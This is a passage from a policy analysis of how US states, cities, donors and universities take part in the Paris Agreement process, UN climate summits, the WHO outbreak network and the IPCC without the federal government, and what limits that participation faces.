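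Leading states have limited room to do more because many have already adopted the strongest policies available to them. Zhao and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in other states, which account for nearly 80% of the growth in electricity demand in all three scenarios. They point to ambitious cities in reluctant states, such as Austin in Texas, and to the falling cost of solar and wind power. A governor with no interest in the Paris Agreement may still approve a solar farm because it is cheap, which would help meet the target but would be hard to call participation in the agreement.

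The Alliance's current members produced a little over 40% of US emissions in 2005. If they all met their 2035 target and emissions in the rest of the country stayed at their 2023 level, US emissions would be only 35–37% below 2005 levels, according to a rough calculation from the Alliance's figures. The second scenario in *Pathways to 2035* gives a larger reduction because it also includes falling emissions in the other states.

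These studies come from supporters of climate action. Bloomberg Philanthropies funded both the America's Pledge analysis and *Pathways to 2035*, and the University of Maryland presents the second as a joint report with America Is All In, whose members the report covers. These ties are a good reason to compare the studies' numbers with other estimates, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

Rhodium Group's 2025 outlook projected a 26–35% cut in emissions by 2035 under current policies, so the Maryland study's starting point of 35% is at the optimistic end. If the true figure were 26% and the leading states added the same nine points, the country would reach only 35%. The estimate of the states' contribution has more support. *U.S. States Can Make Significant Impact on U.S. Emissions Despite Federal Headwinds*, an analysis of Rhodium's projections by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy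 group, also found that leading states could close a third of the gap to the US target by meeting their goals. Both estimates assume that states will take action they have so far only promised or might promise.

Federal policy appears to make a larger difference than the leading states can. In 2024 Rhodium expected emissions to fall by 38–56% by 2035. A year later it had lowered the bottom of that range by 12 points and the top by 21, which Gaffney and King attribute largely to the loss of tax credits and the repeal of federal climate rules. The nine points that leading states might add would not make up for even the smaller of these reductions. The U.S. Climate Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), for which the consultancy E3 did the modelling, claims only that the Alliance's members "can help mitigate the loss of federal leadership".

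Other countries and the UN also included the former national target in their plans, which they do not do with the governors' promise. In October 2026 the UN's yearly Emissions Gap Report estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if countries kept their pledges. That was 0.3°C more than the comparable estimate a year before, even though 24 governors had kept the former national target. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) explains that the report linked a higher risk of warming to the US decision to abandon its pledge.

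### Whose cuts are they?

By 2023, members of the U.S. Climate Alliance had cut their emissions to 24% below 2005 levels, compared with 16% in the rest of the country and 19% nationally, according to the coalition's latest published results (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2025). Rhodium Group calculated these figures from federal data, so they are not simply the coalition's own estimates. Members' economies grew by 34% over a similar period, which at least rules out recession as the explanation.

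But the comparison starts in 2005, twelve years before the Alliance existed, and many of the founding states joined partly because they already had strong climate policies. A fair test of the Alliance itself would compare members with similar non-members since 2017, which is not possible with the published figures.

The available yearly figures show that emissions from U.S. Climate Alliance members changed in line with national emissions. Members' emissions rose slightly in 2022, which the Alliance (2024) acknowledged was "consistent with national trends", and fell by 3.5% in 2023, the same rate as in the country as a whole.

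The Alliance said in March 2026 that it was on track to meet its goal of cutting emissions to 26% below 2005 levels by 2025, but this may be too optimistic. National emissions fell by 0.5% in 2024 and then rose by 2.4% in 2025. If members' emissions changed at the same rates, they ended 2025 about 23% below 2005 levels. Data revisions could shift the result either way. Better data and a change of method have already raised the Alliance's reported cut for 2022 from 19% to 21%.

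Past progress is hard to credit to governors because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the national reduction in emissions came mainly from burning less coal and using energy more efficiently. Coal-fired generation has shrunk by 64% since its peak in 2007, and cheap natural gas caused much of that decline. When the price of gas rose by 58% in 2025, coal generation grew by 13%, and coalitions of governors could not prevent it.

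Supporters can reasonably reply that state policy helped displace coal. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia require utilities to supply a minimum share of renewable or clean electricity, and Zhao and colleagues credit such requirements with close to half of the growth in US renewable generation since 2000. Consistent with this, the Alliance's largest cuts were in electricity, where emissions have fallen 45% since 2005, compared with only 17% in transport. It remains unclear how much of the fall in electricity emissions the states caused and how much was part of a national decline.

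Whether states can keep cutting emissions without the federal government will stay unclear for a while. Kolus and colleagues expect national emissions to fall substantially until 2027 as developers hurry to finish wind and solar projects in time to claim expiring federal tax credits. Governors will probably cite those cuts as evidence that states can carry on alone, although many of the cuts will result from the federal credits.

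### How the federal government can stop the states

Transport is the Alliance's largest source of emissions and the area where the states have lost the most power. The federal Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may then adopt California's rules. California and 12 other states had used this power to require that all new cars and light trucks produce no exhaust emissions by 2035. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the waiver.

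California sued immediately, S&P Global reported. But Kolus and colleagues expect "a long uphill battle" and leave the rules out of their projections, along with the similar rules for heavier trucks that California and ten other states had adopted. Zhao and colleagues also assume the waiver is gone. In their second scenario, leading states use other means, such as subsidies, to raise the electric share of new passenger car sales to 46% in 2035. That share reaches 80% only if the federal government brings back its own standards.

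An executive order of April 2025 told the attorney general to identify state laws that burden energy production, especially those dealing with climate change, and to act against any that might be unlawful. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government has to persuade a court. It failed to do so with California's carbon market and is now trying in Minnesota. Even an unsuccessful case takes time and may discourage investors who need to know which rules will apply in ten years.

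The federal government can also obstruct a state policy without challenging it. Several states require their utilities to buy offshore wind power, but wind farms in federal waters need federal permits. Kolus and colleagues no longer count these requirements because of repeated delays and federal action against offshore wind. The loss of tax credits has a similar effect onshore, where state renewable requirements remain in force but cost more to meet.

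States still have wide powers over electricity supply and buildings, and an executive order alone could not remove them. In the Maryland group's second scenario, electricity emissions fall to 55% below 2021 levels by 2035, compared with 41% under current policies. Those extra 14 percentage points are the least vulnerable part of the cuts the leading states might deliver, because they depend least on federal permission.

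The government's withdrawal has also affected the data that all these estimates depend on. The EPA has not published its inventory of US emissions for the second year running, and it released the figures for 2023 only after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. States have begun expanding their own reporting rules, but they generally cannot demand data from companies with no real connection to the state, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

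The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability has almost completely replaced a federal service by compiling a national emissions inventory using the EPA's method. Kolus and colleagues now use this inventory for every year from 2005 to 2024. It lacks official standing and depends partly on data from large polluters that the EPA may stop collecting. The centre also produced *Pathways to 2035*, which estimates what states could achieve, so it now compiles the figures that will be used to check its own estimates.

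## Attending and paying for the climate talks without a national delegation

When the US government stays away from a UN climate summit, other Americans can still attend, meet ministers and help pay the organisers, as they did in Antalya in November 2026. But they attended as observers, without the negotiating powers that even the smallest party has, and it is hard to show that their presence changed any other country's decisions.

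### What only a party can do

The parties to the UN climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, which means a text passes if no party formally objects. Summit presidents have occasionally overruled a lone objector, as the Mexican president of the 2010 summit did with Bolivia, but an objection usually has great influence.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, used this power on the last day in Antalya. Its lead negotiator, Kathy Jetn̄il-Kijiner, told the closing session, "We cannot accept this text" (Ganivatu, *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31*, 2026). The text was part of the "Antalya pact", the summit's main political statement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact, and it failed. California, which has roughly a thousand times as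 many people as the Marshall Islands, had no right to object.

Parties also shape a text long before anyone objects to it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) describes groups of countries going in turn to the Turkish and Australian presidencies on the last Saturday evening to say what they would refuse. The EU and some small island states wanted the pact to mention a roadmap away from fossil fuels. Other developing countries insisted that it contain only what everyone accepted. The account relies on unnamed sources and clearly blames the EU, but it places only party representatives in those meetings. The effects also outlast the summit, because unfinished items go automatically onto the next session's agenda.

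Only a party to the Paris Agreement can submit a target under it and go through its reviews of progress. These reviews give other governments a formal occasion to question a country's promises.

Observers have more limited rights than parties. Under the convention, a qualified organisation may attend unless at least a third of the parties present object. Its representatives can follow open meetings, hold events, speak when the chair invites them and talk privately with delegates.

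The US government was still a party to the convention, so in Antalya it could have negotiated and blocked decisions under that treaty and observed the Paris Agreement sessions. American visitors could not use those rights on its behalf.

### From Bonn to Antalya

The United States was still a party to the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, and sent a small delegation to the Bonn summit in November 2017, five months after Trump announced the first withdrawal. The federal government did not provide the usual American exhibition space, so other Americans set up the U.S. Climate Action pavilion. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg's foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, paid for most of it, according to the foundation's *Michael R. Bloomberg provides funding for UN Climate Change Secretariat*. At the summit, Bloomberg and California's governor, Jerry Brown, launched the first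 America's Pledge report. Although the unofficial American attendees could publicly contradict the federal government, foreign negotiators could still ask an American official for the country's position on a text.

The United States sent no federal delegation to the climate talks in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. This had never happened before, according to SEEC, a climate group of House Democrats. The country was still a party to the Paris Agreement, because its notice period had two months to run, so it had the right to negotiate but no one there to do so. The Trump administration preferred to deal with countries one at a time. Climate Home News' *After Trump's pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap* had reported in January that Bloomberg would pay towards the American share of the secretariat's costs.

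The Guardian reported that more than 100 state and local leaders planned to go to Belém, including the governor of Wisconsin and the mayor of Phoenix. Two governors met Simon Stiell, the head of the climate secretariat, to discuss how subnational governments could help meet global goals, according to America Is All In (2026). But a federal government shutdown kept congressional delegations of both parties at home, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI), a non-profit organisation.

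The lawmakers came to Antalya a year later. *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (Naharnet, 2026), an Associated Press report, put the American delegation at more than 120 state, local and business leaders. It included 18 members of Congress, all Democrats, along with Governor Newsom, several mayors, former vice president Al Gore and former secretary of state John Kerry. *COP31* (Moorhead, 2026) gave a count of more than 120 elected officials, which is probably too high because the group included business leaders and people who had left office.

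Representative Mike Levin of California said he and his colleagues had attended 60 to 70 meetings by 19 November. Apart from promising that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement, they mostly offered good intentions. They hoped to rebuild the country's credibility (Berwyn, *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks*, 2026), and Levin said they would restore trust "over time".

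Foreign officials were friendly, but most of them did not treat the visitors as a substitute for the US government:

- Denmark's climate minister, Samira Nawa, regretted that the United States had turned its back on climate action and said that the rest "have to do our part".
- Spain's environment minister, Sara Aagesen, said the Democrats' midterm victory gave "a lot of hope". Spain is working on climate agreements with California and Washington State.
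- Ilana Seid, Palau's UN ambassador and chair of the Alliance of Small Island States, missed the pressure that American negotiators used to apply. Without them, Seid said, no big country was really trying to influence decisions.

Taylor Rogers, a White House spokeswoman, said the United States was "focused on common sense, not climate nonsense" and would keep working with allies on affordable and reliable energy.

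Quebec's climate envoy, Jean Lemire, said that before the midterms some state and local governments had feared federal retribution if they did much on climate change, but that the result had "completely changed" their thinking. A government may therefore discourage unofficial participation without banning it. The large turnout in Antalya was partly due to an election that had just gone well for the visitors, so it is a poor guide to turnout in a less favourable year.

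### Who paid the American share

Private donors can replace a government's money more easily than its negotiators, at least when the sum is small. In 2017 Bloomberg pledged up to $15 million to support the UN climate secretariat, according to Fortune (2025). The first payment, in April 2018, was $4.5 million, which Bloomberg Philanthropies described as 60% of the support expected from the US government that year. Congress had just approved $3 million, down from about $7.5 million in earlier years. The two sums together came to $7.5 million, about the same as the earlier US contribution.

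The secretariat welcomed Bloomberg's 2018 gift when many parties had not paid what they owed. It planned to use the money to support developing countries, reach out to cities and businesses, and improve its information technology, according to UNFCCC's *Bloomberg Philanthropies Supports Climate Action* (2018). Bloomberg gave another $5.5 million in 2019, part of which covered basic running costs at the secretariat's headquarters in Bonn, Bloomberg Philanthropies said.

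These gifts helped to fund the secretariat, but they do not seem to have paid off what the US government owed. The government later paid €3.4 million in arrears for 2010 to 2023, on top of €7.2 million for 2024, according to The Optimist Daily (2025). The United States normally provides about 21% of the secretariat's core budget. Its payment for 2024 was about 6% of the total budget, which also includes large voluntary contributions.

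In January 2025 Bloomberg promised to fill the funding gap again and to help maintain US emissions reporting. In the first eight months of 2026, the foundation gave the secretariat's voluntary fund $12.05 million, according to the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). This was nearly a third of the fund's receipts, almost twice Germany's contribution, and more than the US government had paid in dues for 2024.

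Bloomberg's contributions exceeded the missing American dues, but the fund pays for supplementary activities, while dues go to the core budget. It is also unclear how much of the $12.05 million was meant to replace US money. Stiell thanked Bloomberg for the 2025 pledge but also said that government funding "remains essential".

The secretariat is also becoming dependent on a few private donors. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Wellcome Trust and two smaller foundations together provided just over half of the voluntary fund's income in the first eight months of 2026. A foundation can change its priorities faster than a treaty's members can change their scale of dues, and it does not have to explain its decision to them.

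No philanthropist has offered to replace American climate finance, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. The United States had pledged up to $3 billion by 2020 and had paid $1 billion when Trump announced the first withdrawal. Bloomberg's $4.5 million gift went to the secretariat, although *Michael Bloomberg Is Footing $4.5 Million...* (Detrick, 2018) described it as a payment towards that pledge. Even as climate finance, it would have covered less than 0.25% of the unpaid $2 billion.

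For many developing countries, climate finance matters more than the secretariat's budget. Many of them criticised the lack of progress on it in Antalya, where Jetn̄il-Kijiner complained that partners had arrived "with empty hands". The parties there did not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation. Bloomberg's contribution in 2026 equals one ten-thousandth of that target. It helps to keep the meetings going but does not provide the climate finance that poorer countries seek there.

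### Can visitors sustain a norm?

Murthy (2020), in *The Constitutionality of State and Local “Norm Sustaining” Actions*, argues that states and cities can strengthen the norms of the Paris Agreement by acting in line with it, even though they cannot be parties to it. For example, when they publicly measure their progress against the US target, they signal to other countries that a significant part of the United States is still committed.

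The argument draws on the legal scholar Harold Koh's theory of transnational legal process, which holds that international rules gain force as officials, courts and others keep interpreting them and build them into domestic law. It is harder for a president to remove a treaty's goals from the laws of two dozen states than to withdraw from the treaty.

This argument is convincing about what happens inside the United States, where states wrote climate goals into law. Its international half is harder to establish, because it requires other governments to notice what the states are doing, take it as a sign of the country's future course, and therefore stay in the agreement or keep a target they would otherwise have weakened.

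No other party left the Paris Agreement during the first American absence. In January 2026, according to America Is All In, leaving the convention would still have made the United States the only country outside it. This record fits Murthy's argument, but countries also had other reasons to stay. Membership costs little, each party sets its own target, and poorer members hope for finance. During the first exit, they could also reasonably expect a new US president to reverse it.

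The evidence on targets and ambition is mostly opinion. José Reyeros, an activist with the Make Polluters Pay campaign, said in Antalya that American absence made it easier for others to avoid strong action and had caused "a lot of backtracking". If he is right, the presence of more than 120 American visitors did not prevent it. Nawa's remark suggests the opposite, but Denmark's minister cited the federal government's departure, rather than the loyalty of American states, as the reason for others to act.

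The results of the summits don't support Murthy's case either. The American presence was larger in Antalya than in Belém, but the parties agreed on a final political decision in Belém and not in Antalya. The dispute in Antalya was between other countries, over fossil fuels and finance, so it would be unfair to blame the American visitors for the failure. But the comparison doesn't suggest that their presence made agreement easier.

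A better test would be to study governments that seriously considered weakening a target or leaving, and find out what their officials knew about American states and whether it affected the decision. Without such evidence, only smaller effects are reasonably clear. Volcovici judged that the visitors' message was important for other delegations' morale, and the visitors' contacts may lead to practical agreements such as those Spain is discussing. Neither effect replaces the influence that Seid described, which came from the size and power of the United States.

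### Promises from one party

The visitors may also do harm by promising what they cannot deliver. Representative Casten acknowledged before the summit that the Democrats would not yet be in the majority when they arrived, Hürriyet Daily News reported. They take control of Congress in January 2027, but rejoining the Paris Agreement will still require a willing president, and a later president could leave again. A government that expected in 2017 that the United States would come back saw it return in 2021 and reverse course by 2025. If that government plans around a second return that never happens, it may trust the next American promise even less.

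The visitors' defenders can reply that foreign ministers follow American elections and know to discount a politician's forecast. Levin conceded that restoring trust would not happen overnight. Some of the visitors also have powers of their own. A governor can sign a memorandum with Spain, and members of Congress can vote to fund the secretariat. In 2018 a Republican-controlled Congress approved $3 million for it even though Trump had proposed steep cuts to international climate programmes. The new Democratic majorities could try to do the same, although Trump could veto the bill.

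This reply works for limited promises but not for an assurance that the United States will return. The group of lawmakers was all Democratic, which also made American participation look dependent on which party wins. The delegations that the shutdown kept away from Belém came from both parties, and EESI argued that their presence would have shown solidarity despite their different priorities. A few Republicans in Antalya might have given other governments a better idea of what would survive the next election, even if they promised much less.

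## Taking part in technical work: the WHO outbreak network and the IPCC

Much of an international organisation's work happens outside the meetings where governments make decisions. Epidemiologists share information about new outbreaks and climate scientists write assessments without having to represent a country. The WHO and the IPCC both let institutions take part in this work without their government's approval. Six US state health departments and a group of American universities have kept Americans involved in this way as the federal government has pulled out of both bodies. They still rely on governments for formal notice of outbreaks and for the decisions needed to publish climate reports.

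### Six states and a city

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is a partnership of more than 360 institutions that helps countries detect and contain outbreaks. It dates from 2000, when health leaders concluded that poor coordination was slowing their response to epidemics. A WHO team runs it day to day, advised by a 21-member steering committee. Its members include national health agencies, laboratories, universities, aid groups and UN agencies. Members have responded to more than 175 emergencies in 114 countries, according to *Colorado's Involvement in National and Global Public Health Networks*, a briefing for the state's legislators (Lattof, 2026).

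Institutions apply to GOARN on their own behalf. "We welcome anyone who wants to be part of GOARN," Maria Van Kerkhove, who directs the WHO's work on epidemic threats, told reporters in February 2026 (Cullinan, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*, 2026). A few American universities, including Tulane in New Orleans, already belonged. State health departments had not joined because they relied on the federal government to pass on what it learned, according to States Newsroom's *3 states and New York City join global disease response network* (2026).

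California was the first state to join GOARN. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom meets with World Health Organization Director-General* (2026) announced the state's membership on 23 January, a day after the date the US government gives for its exit from the WHO. Illinois followed on 3 February, New York City on 5 February and New York State on 10 February. GOARN accepted Colorado in March. The hospital association WSHA counted Washington State as the fifth state health department to join, and Hawaii then brought the total to six states and one city. GOARN told Hawaii on 19 March that it had been accepted, and the state announced this on 8 April in the Hawaiʻi Department of Health's *DOH JOINS GLOBAL OUTBREAK ALERT AND RESPONSE NETWORK* (2026).

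Wisconsin may have become the seventh. Its governor promised in February to sign an executive order on joining, according to WisPolitics' *Gov. Evers* (2026), but that does not confirm that the state is now a member.

### What membership brings

An official from California's health department joins a weekly 5 a.m. call about health emergencies around the world. Members of GOARN, the WHO outbreak network, also receive regular outbreak reports and can use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a WHO platform that continuously scans public sources for signs of disease. In January the department's director, Erica Pan, said her staff were only just being trained on the platform, according to the NPR report *As the U.S. bids adieu to the World Health Organization*, carried by WRVO.

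In return, GOARN partners commit to sharing their expertise. The states differ in what they can offer. The Illinois Department of Public Health's *Illinois Joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026) lists genomic sequencing, wastewater monitoring and staff who can deploy quickly. Hawaii has long experience of running a health service across remote islands, which is useful to its Pacific neighbours. Lattof writes that Colorado cannot respond to outbreaks abroad but could give technical advice. California presented its handling of bird flu to the network's members before it joined. However, the states seem to have joined mainly to receive information, and for now the other members would probably not lose much if a state left.

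GOARN partners are not WHO members, so they have no vote at WHO meetings and cannot attend the many that are open only to member states. They also have no place in the formal system for reporting outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, which legally bind the WHO's member states, each government designates a national office to notify the WHO of serious health events and receive its messages. California has no such office. It can hear about an outbreak on the weekly call, but official notice goes between the WHO and national governments, and California receives it only if one of them passes it on.

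States may also have to go through a national government to get emergency help. Illinois expects "surge support during major public health events", and *Washington joins the World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, from the Washington Governor's Office, promises residents similar support. But GOARN sends experts when WHO member states ask for them, according to the WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026). Partners in the Western Pacific had supported nine experts on six such missions by September 2026, including one to measles outbreaks in Viet Nam. It is unclear whether a governor could ask for a team while the federal government insists that the United States is no longer a member.

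Ali Khan, a public health dean in Nebraska who once sat on GOARN's steering committee, told States Newsroom that joining the network "doesn't substitute for the U.S. withdrawal from the WHO". He thinks it lets states keep watching for outbreaks themselves. Even this limited benefit may be valuable to a state with a large international airport.

### Two outbreaks in 2026

A serious outbreak soon followed. In early April 2026 the cruise ship MV Hondius left Argentina, and on 11 April the first passenger died of what turned out to be Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass from person to person. The British government reported a cluster of cases to the WHO on 2 May. By then 34 passengers had left the ship, and 147 passengers and crew were still aboard.

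The WHO then coordinated with ten countries. *The Public Health Response to Hantavirus* (McGowan, Christian and Nilz, 2026) reports that in the United States, federal agencies brought the American passengers home and dealt with foreign governments, while state and local departments traced contacts and watched for symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, told California that some of its residents were on the ship. The California Department of Public Health's *CDPH Aware of California Passengers Exposed to Andes Hantavirus Outbreak* (2026) attributes this and later news of the passengers to the federal government, and does not mention GOARN.

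A network that shares outbreak reports could hardly have done this job, because governments exchange the personal details in passenger lists with each other, and someone had to arrange flights home. GOARN is more likely to help earlier, by warning a state about a disease before any of its residents are known to have been exposed. No public evidence shows that it gave California such a warning in this outbreak.

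The CDC could still supply information partly because it had not cut off the WHO entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Returning passengers from cruise ship being monitored for hantavirus in US* (2026) describes the two agencies working together on the returning passengers. This fits the exception the health department had made in January for Americans' health and safety. But the CDC's experts no longer belonged to the teams sequencing the virus. The Jerusalem Post reported that an epidemiologist quoted by NBC News had warned that the United States might therefore learn the results secondhand.

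California's state laboratory was the only public health laboratory in the United States with a validated test for a hantavirus related to the Andes virus, and the same test detects the Andes virus. The laboratory sped up its preparations to test samples and advised other states' laboratories. This was part of the national response, not participation in the WHO's work, but it suggests that a state can have scarce technical capacity that would be useful to an international network.

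Almost immediately afterwards, on 15 May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared Ebola outbreaks, and in October Nigeria became the fifth country to detect the virus, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Nigeria confirms imported case of Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). The US government directed travellers from the affected region to four airports for screening. San Joaquin County Public Health Services' *Ebola Disease* explains that the CDC then told California which of them were returning to the state, where health officials monitored them for 21 days. Although California had belonged to GOARN for months by then, it still relied on the CDC to identify the people it needed to monitor.

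Neither outbreak clearly shows that membership changed what a state did. Both were also mild tests, because the CDC was still communicating with the states and, at least about hantavirus, with the WHO. The states' own connection would matter more if the CDC stopped communicating with them or the WHO.

### Publicity and unequal access

The federal government has criticised the states without trying to stop them. "States do not set U.S. foreign policy," the health department told NPR in January. In March its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, told States Newsroom that these were "the same democrat-led states and cities" that had closed schools and required masks for toddlers during the Covid pandemic. Neither reply included a legal objection, and one would be hard to make, since states have entered into far more binding arrangements abroad without the consent of Congress.

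The US government itself plans to get outbreak information through bilateral deals. By February 2026 it had signed health memoranda with 16 countries, all in Africa. Cullinan points out that Covid-19 emerged in China, which is unlikely to sign such a deal, and that a European Commission report puts the highest risk of new epidemics in Latin America.

Some conservatives also wanted to keep access to the WHO's information. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the federal government should keep using the open-source platform after leaving, because building another would be difficult and inefficient. He was less sure about California joining, and told NPR that the WHO had not made the state's status clear and that the move might be "just a PR stunt by Newsom".

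The WHO's public welcome to the states in February largely answered the first doubt. As for the second, Newsom did use the announcement for publicity, and it came straight after a meeting with the head of the WHO in Davos. But his health department had been attending the weekly calls for several months before any announcement, which suggests that the arrangement was useful as well as good publicity.

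A more serious worry is that Americans' protection will depend on where they live. Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health at Duke University who supports the states' decision, warned of an "awful, tragic divide" between states that receive better information and those that don't. All six states that have joined have Democratic governors, so the divide would follow party lines.

Sharing information can narrow the gap between states that belong to GOARN, the WHO outbreak network, and those that don't. New York plans to pass on what it learns to nine other north-eastern states, and California hopes to work with states that stay out of the network. The Governors Public Health Alliance, formed by 15 governors in October 2025, is working with Boston University to use BEACON. In this system, AI scans news reports in local languages and experts judge which signals pose a real risk. These arrangements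 mostly reach states whose leaders already want the information. Washington State's former health director warned in the Scientific American article *Trump's Health Cuts Leave States with Gaping Holes in Disease Surveillance* that elected officials might tell some health departments "that they should be more insular".

BEACON cannot replace the WHO either. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs the centre behind it, told Scientific American that a local system could not reproduce information gathered in 194 member countries. She added that CDC staff had lost access to their WHO counterparts. Staff at the two agencies may still trust each other, but a government can order its employees to stop communicating with the WHO.

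The federal government can also weaken the states' efforts by cutting their funding. Washington State was the first to set up an office for tracking disease worldwide, and that office suffered badly after the state lost billions of dollars in federal funding. Since 2002 a federal grant programme has helped to pay for epidemiologists, disease surveillance and emergency coordination in health departments across the country. Without such money, a state could remain a member of GOARN but have no staff available to read the reports.

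### Nominating authors without the State Department

The IPCC separates the work of governments and scientists more sharply than the WHO does. Governments meet in plenary sessions to decide what reports to produce, when to publish them and how to pay for them. Scientists, most of them unpaid, then assess the published research and write the reports. Three reports form the core of each assessment cycle, covering the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of limiting it.

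To become an author, a scientist usually applies through a national focal point, often the country's environment ministry or weather service, which sends a selection of names to the IPCC. The IPCC's bureau, made up of its chair, vice-chairs and working group co-chairs, makes the final choice. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, a Carbon Brief analysis republished by Eco-Business, describes this procedure. But organisations with observer status can also nominate people, and they hold that status independently of their government.

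The second route became important in February 2025. The US government stayed away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, and the State Department, which had nominated experts and paid for their travel under every previous administration, stopped doing both. Ten American institutions with observer status responded by forming the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. They included Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, and small institutions such as the College of the Atlantic in Maine. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), the world's largest association of Earth and space scientists, hosts the alliance.

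With little time before the IPCC's deadline, the organisers of the U.S. Academic Alliance for the IPCC (USAA-IPCC) opened a website for nominations in late February and early March, when nobody knew whether there would be a federal process in time. In April the alliance's members submitted more than 280 names for the seventh assessment report (AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives both 282 and 284). In December they nominated another 33 people for a report on methods of measuring carbon removal.

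In January 2026, when President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from the IPCC, more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts were serving as its authors, review editors or committee members. The alliance said all of them would continue. The alliance had formed partly to prepare for such an order, so the announcement made little practical difference to them.

The alliance and AGU have also raised money for travel. In Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said charitable funding has enabled five Americans writing for a special report on cities to attend authors' meetings in person instead of online. The travel money is small compared with the value of the authors' time. Richard Alley, a Pennsylvania State University geoscientist who used to work on the reports, said a scientist can spend hundreds of hours on them,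 mostly as a volunteer.

These experts meet the test of sustained participation, since their colleagues abroad would have to finish chapters without them if they stopped. The universities also had an easier task than the states, because the IPCC had always relied on individual scientists and needed only a different institution to nominate them.

### How much of the fall came earlier?

The number of American authors has nevertheless fallen steeply. Inside Climate News counted 46 Americans in the panel's records among the 664 authors working on the three main reports, compared with 210 in the fifth cycle, which ended in 2014. That comparison alone may overstate the effect of the federal withdrawal.

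In 2018, Carbon Brief counted 74 authors at US institutions, out of 721, for the sixth cycle, which came between these two. Its count for the present cycle is 55, which is higher than 46 probably because it went by where people work, not by their citizenship. If the older figure of 210 is roughly comparable, the number fell by 136 between the fifth and sixth cycles and by only 19 after that, so nearly nine-tenths of the decline happened while the State Department was still nominating people.

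Americans made up about 10% of all authors in the sixth cycle and about 8% in the seventh. The IPCC has been trying to recruit more widely for years, and for the first time more than half of its authors come from developing and emerging economies. Skea also pointed to the growing share of climate research from China and India. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers, who chairs the alliance, said she was not concerned about the smaller American contingent "because it's made space for other folks".

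The IPCC had plenty of American candidates, as the alliance alone nominated about five times as many people as there are authors at US institutions. McElwee told Inside Climate News that the alliance had kept the number of US scientists as high as in the previous cycle. Carbon Brief's figures do not support this for the authors selected, though it may be true of the nominees.

The withdrawal appears to explain part of the most recent drop. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for weather and ocean science, had eight authors in the sixth cycle. It has one in the seventh, and the IPCC lists that author as having retired in April 2025. The loss of these seven authors accounts for more than a third of the fall since 2018. According to a report cited by Carbon Brief, Trump had ordered federal scientists at NOAA and a related research programme to stop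 work on IPCC assessments.

An observer university can nominate a federal scientist but cannot give that scientist permission to take part. The alliance could therefore replace the missing nominations much more easily than the missing federal scientists. University scientists have more freedom but are not completely protected. McElwee's main concern was that the chosen authors get support and that the federal government not tell them what they may do.

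### The co-chair and her staff

Katherine Calvin's case shows how much support a government can withdraw from an IPCC official it cannot remove from office. Calvin was NASA's chief scientist and also co-chair of the IPCC working group on limiting climate change, a post to which governments had elected her. In February 2025 NASA stopped her from travelling to the IPCC session in Hangzhou. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* reports that NASA also ended its funding for a technical support unit, the staff who help a working group's authors. The Trump administration later dismissed her from NASA.

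Calvin remained co-chair. After the IPCC chose its authors, Skea said he saw no prospect of her leaving the post, according to Inside Climate News. She helps direct a group of 222 scientists, including 15 others from the United States.

For the IPCC this was a fairly good outcome, because it kept an experienced climate modeller who had contributed significantly to earlier reports. But a co-chair also needs a salary, a travel budget and an office, which NASA had provided. A charity can buy a plane ticket at short notice, but replacing a unit of trained staff for the years an assessment takes is a larger commitment. The donor may also have no say in the work it pays for.

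### What the authors cannot settle

By October 2026 the authors' greatest difficulty was that governments had still not agreed when the three reports should appear, a problem that had little to do with who nominated the authors. Governments met in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, from 12 to 16 October and failed to agree on dates for the sixth session running. They also left without a budget, and Skea suspended the meeting, calling it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

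The dispute is about the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. One group of countries wants all three reports published in time to inform it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal of those that want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. Their side argues that the faster schedule leaves too little time, because the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, and that fitting the science to the stocktake would politicise it. A Pacific climate envoy called the delay a "travesty".

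Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed seven possible timetables to four, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Two would publish everything by October 2028. A third would delay the mitigation report until February 2029, and the last would delay both disputed reports until later that year. The chapter authors know best how long their work will take, but they have no part in the governments' consensus.

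The American universities were in the same position. On 21 October the alliance's steering committee thanked the authors for their work, encouraged governments to agree on a timetable and a budget, and said many of its members would be in Antalya the following month to argue for the assessments. But it could not offer a compromise on behalf of the United States or promise American money in exchange for one.

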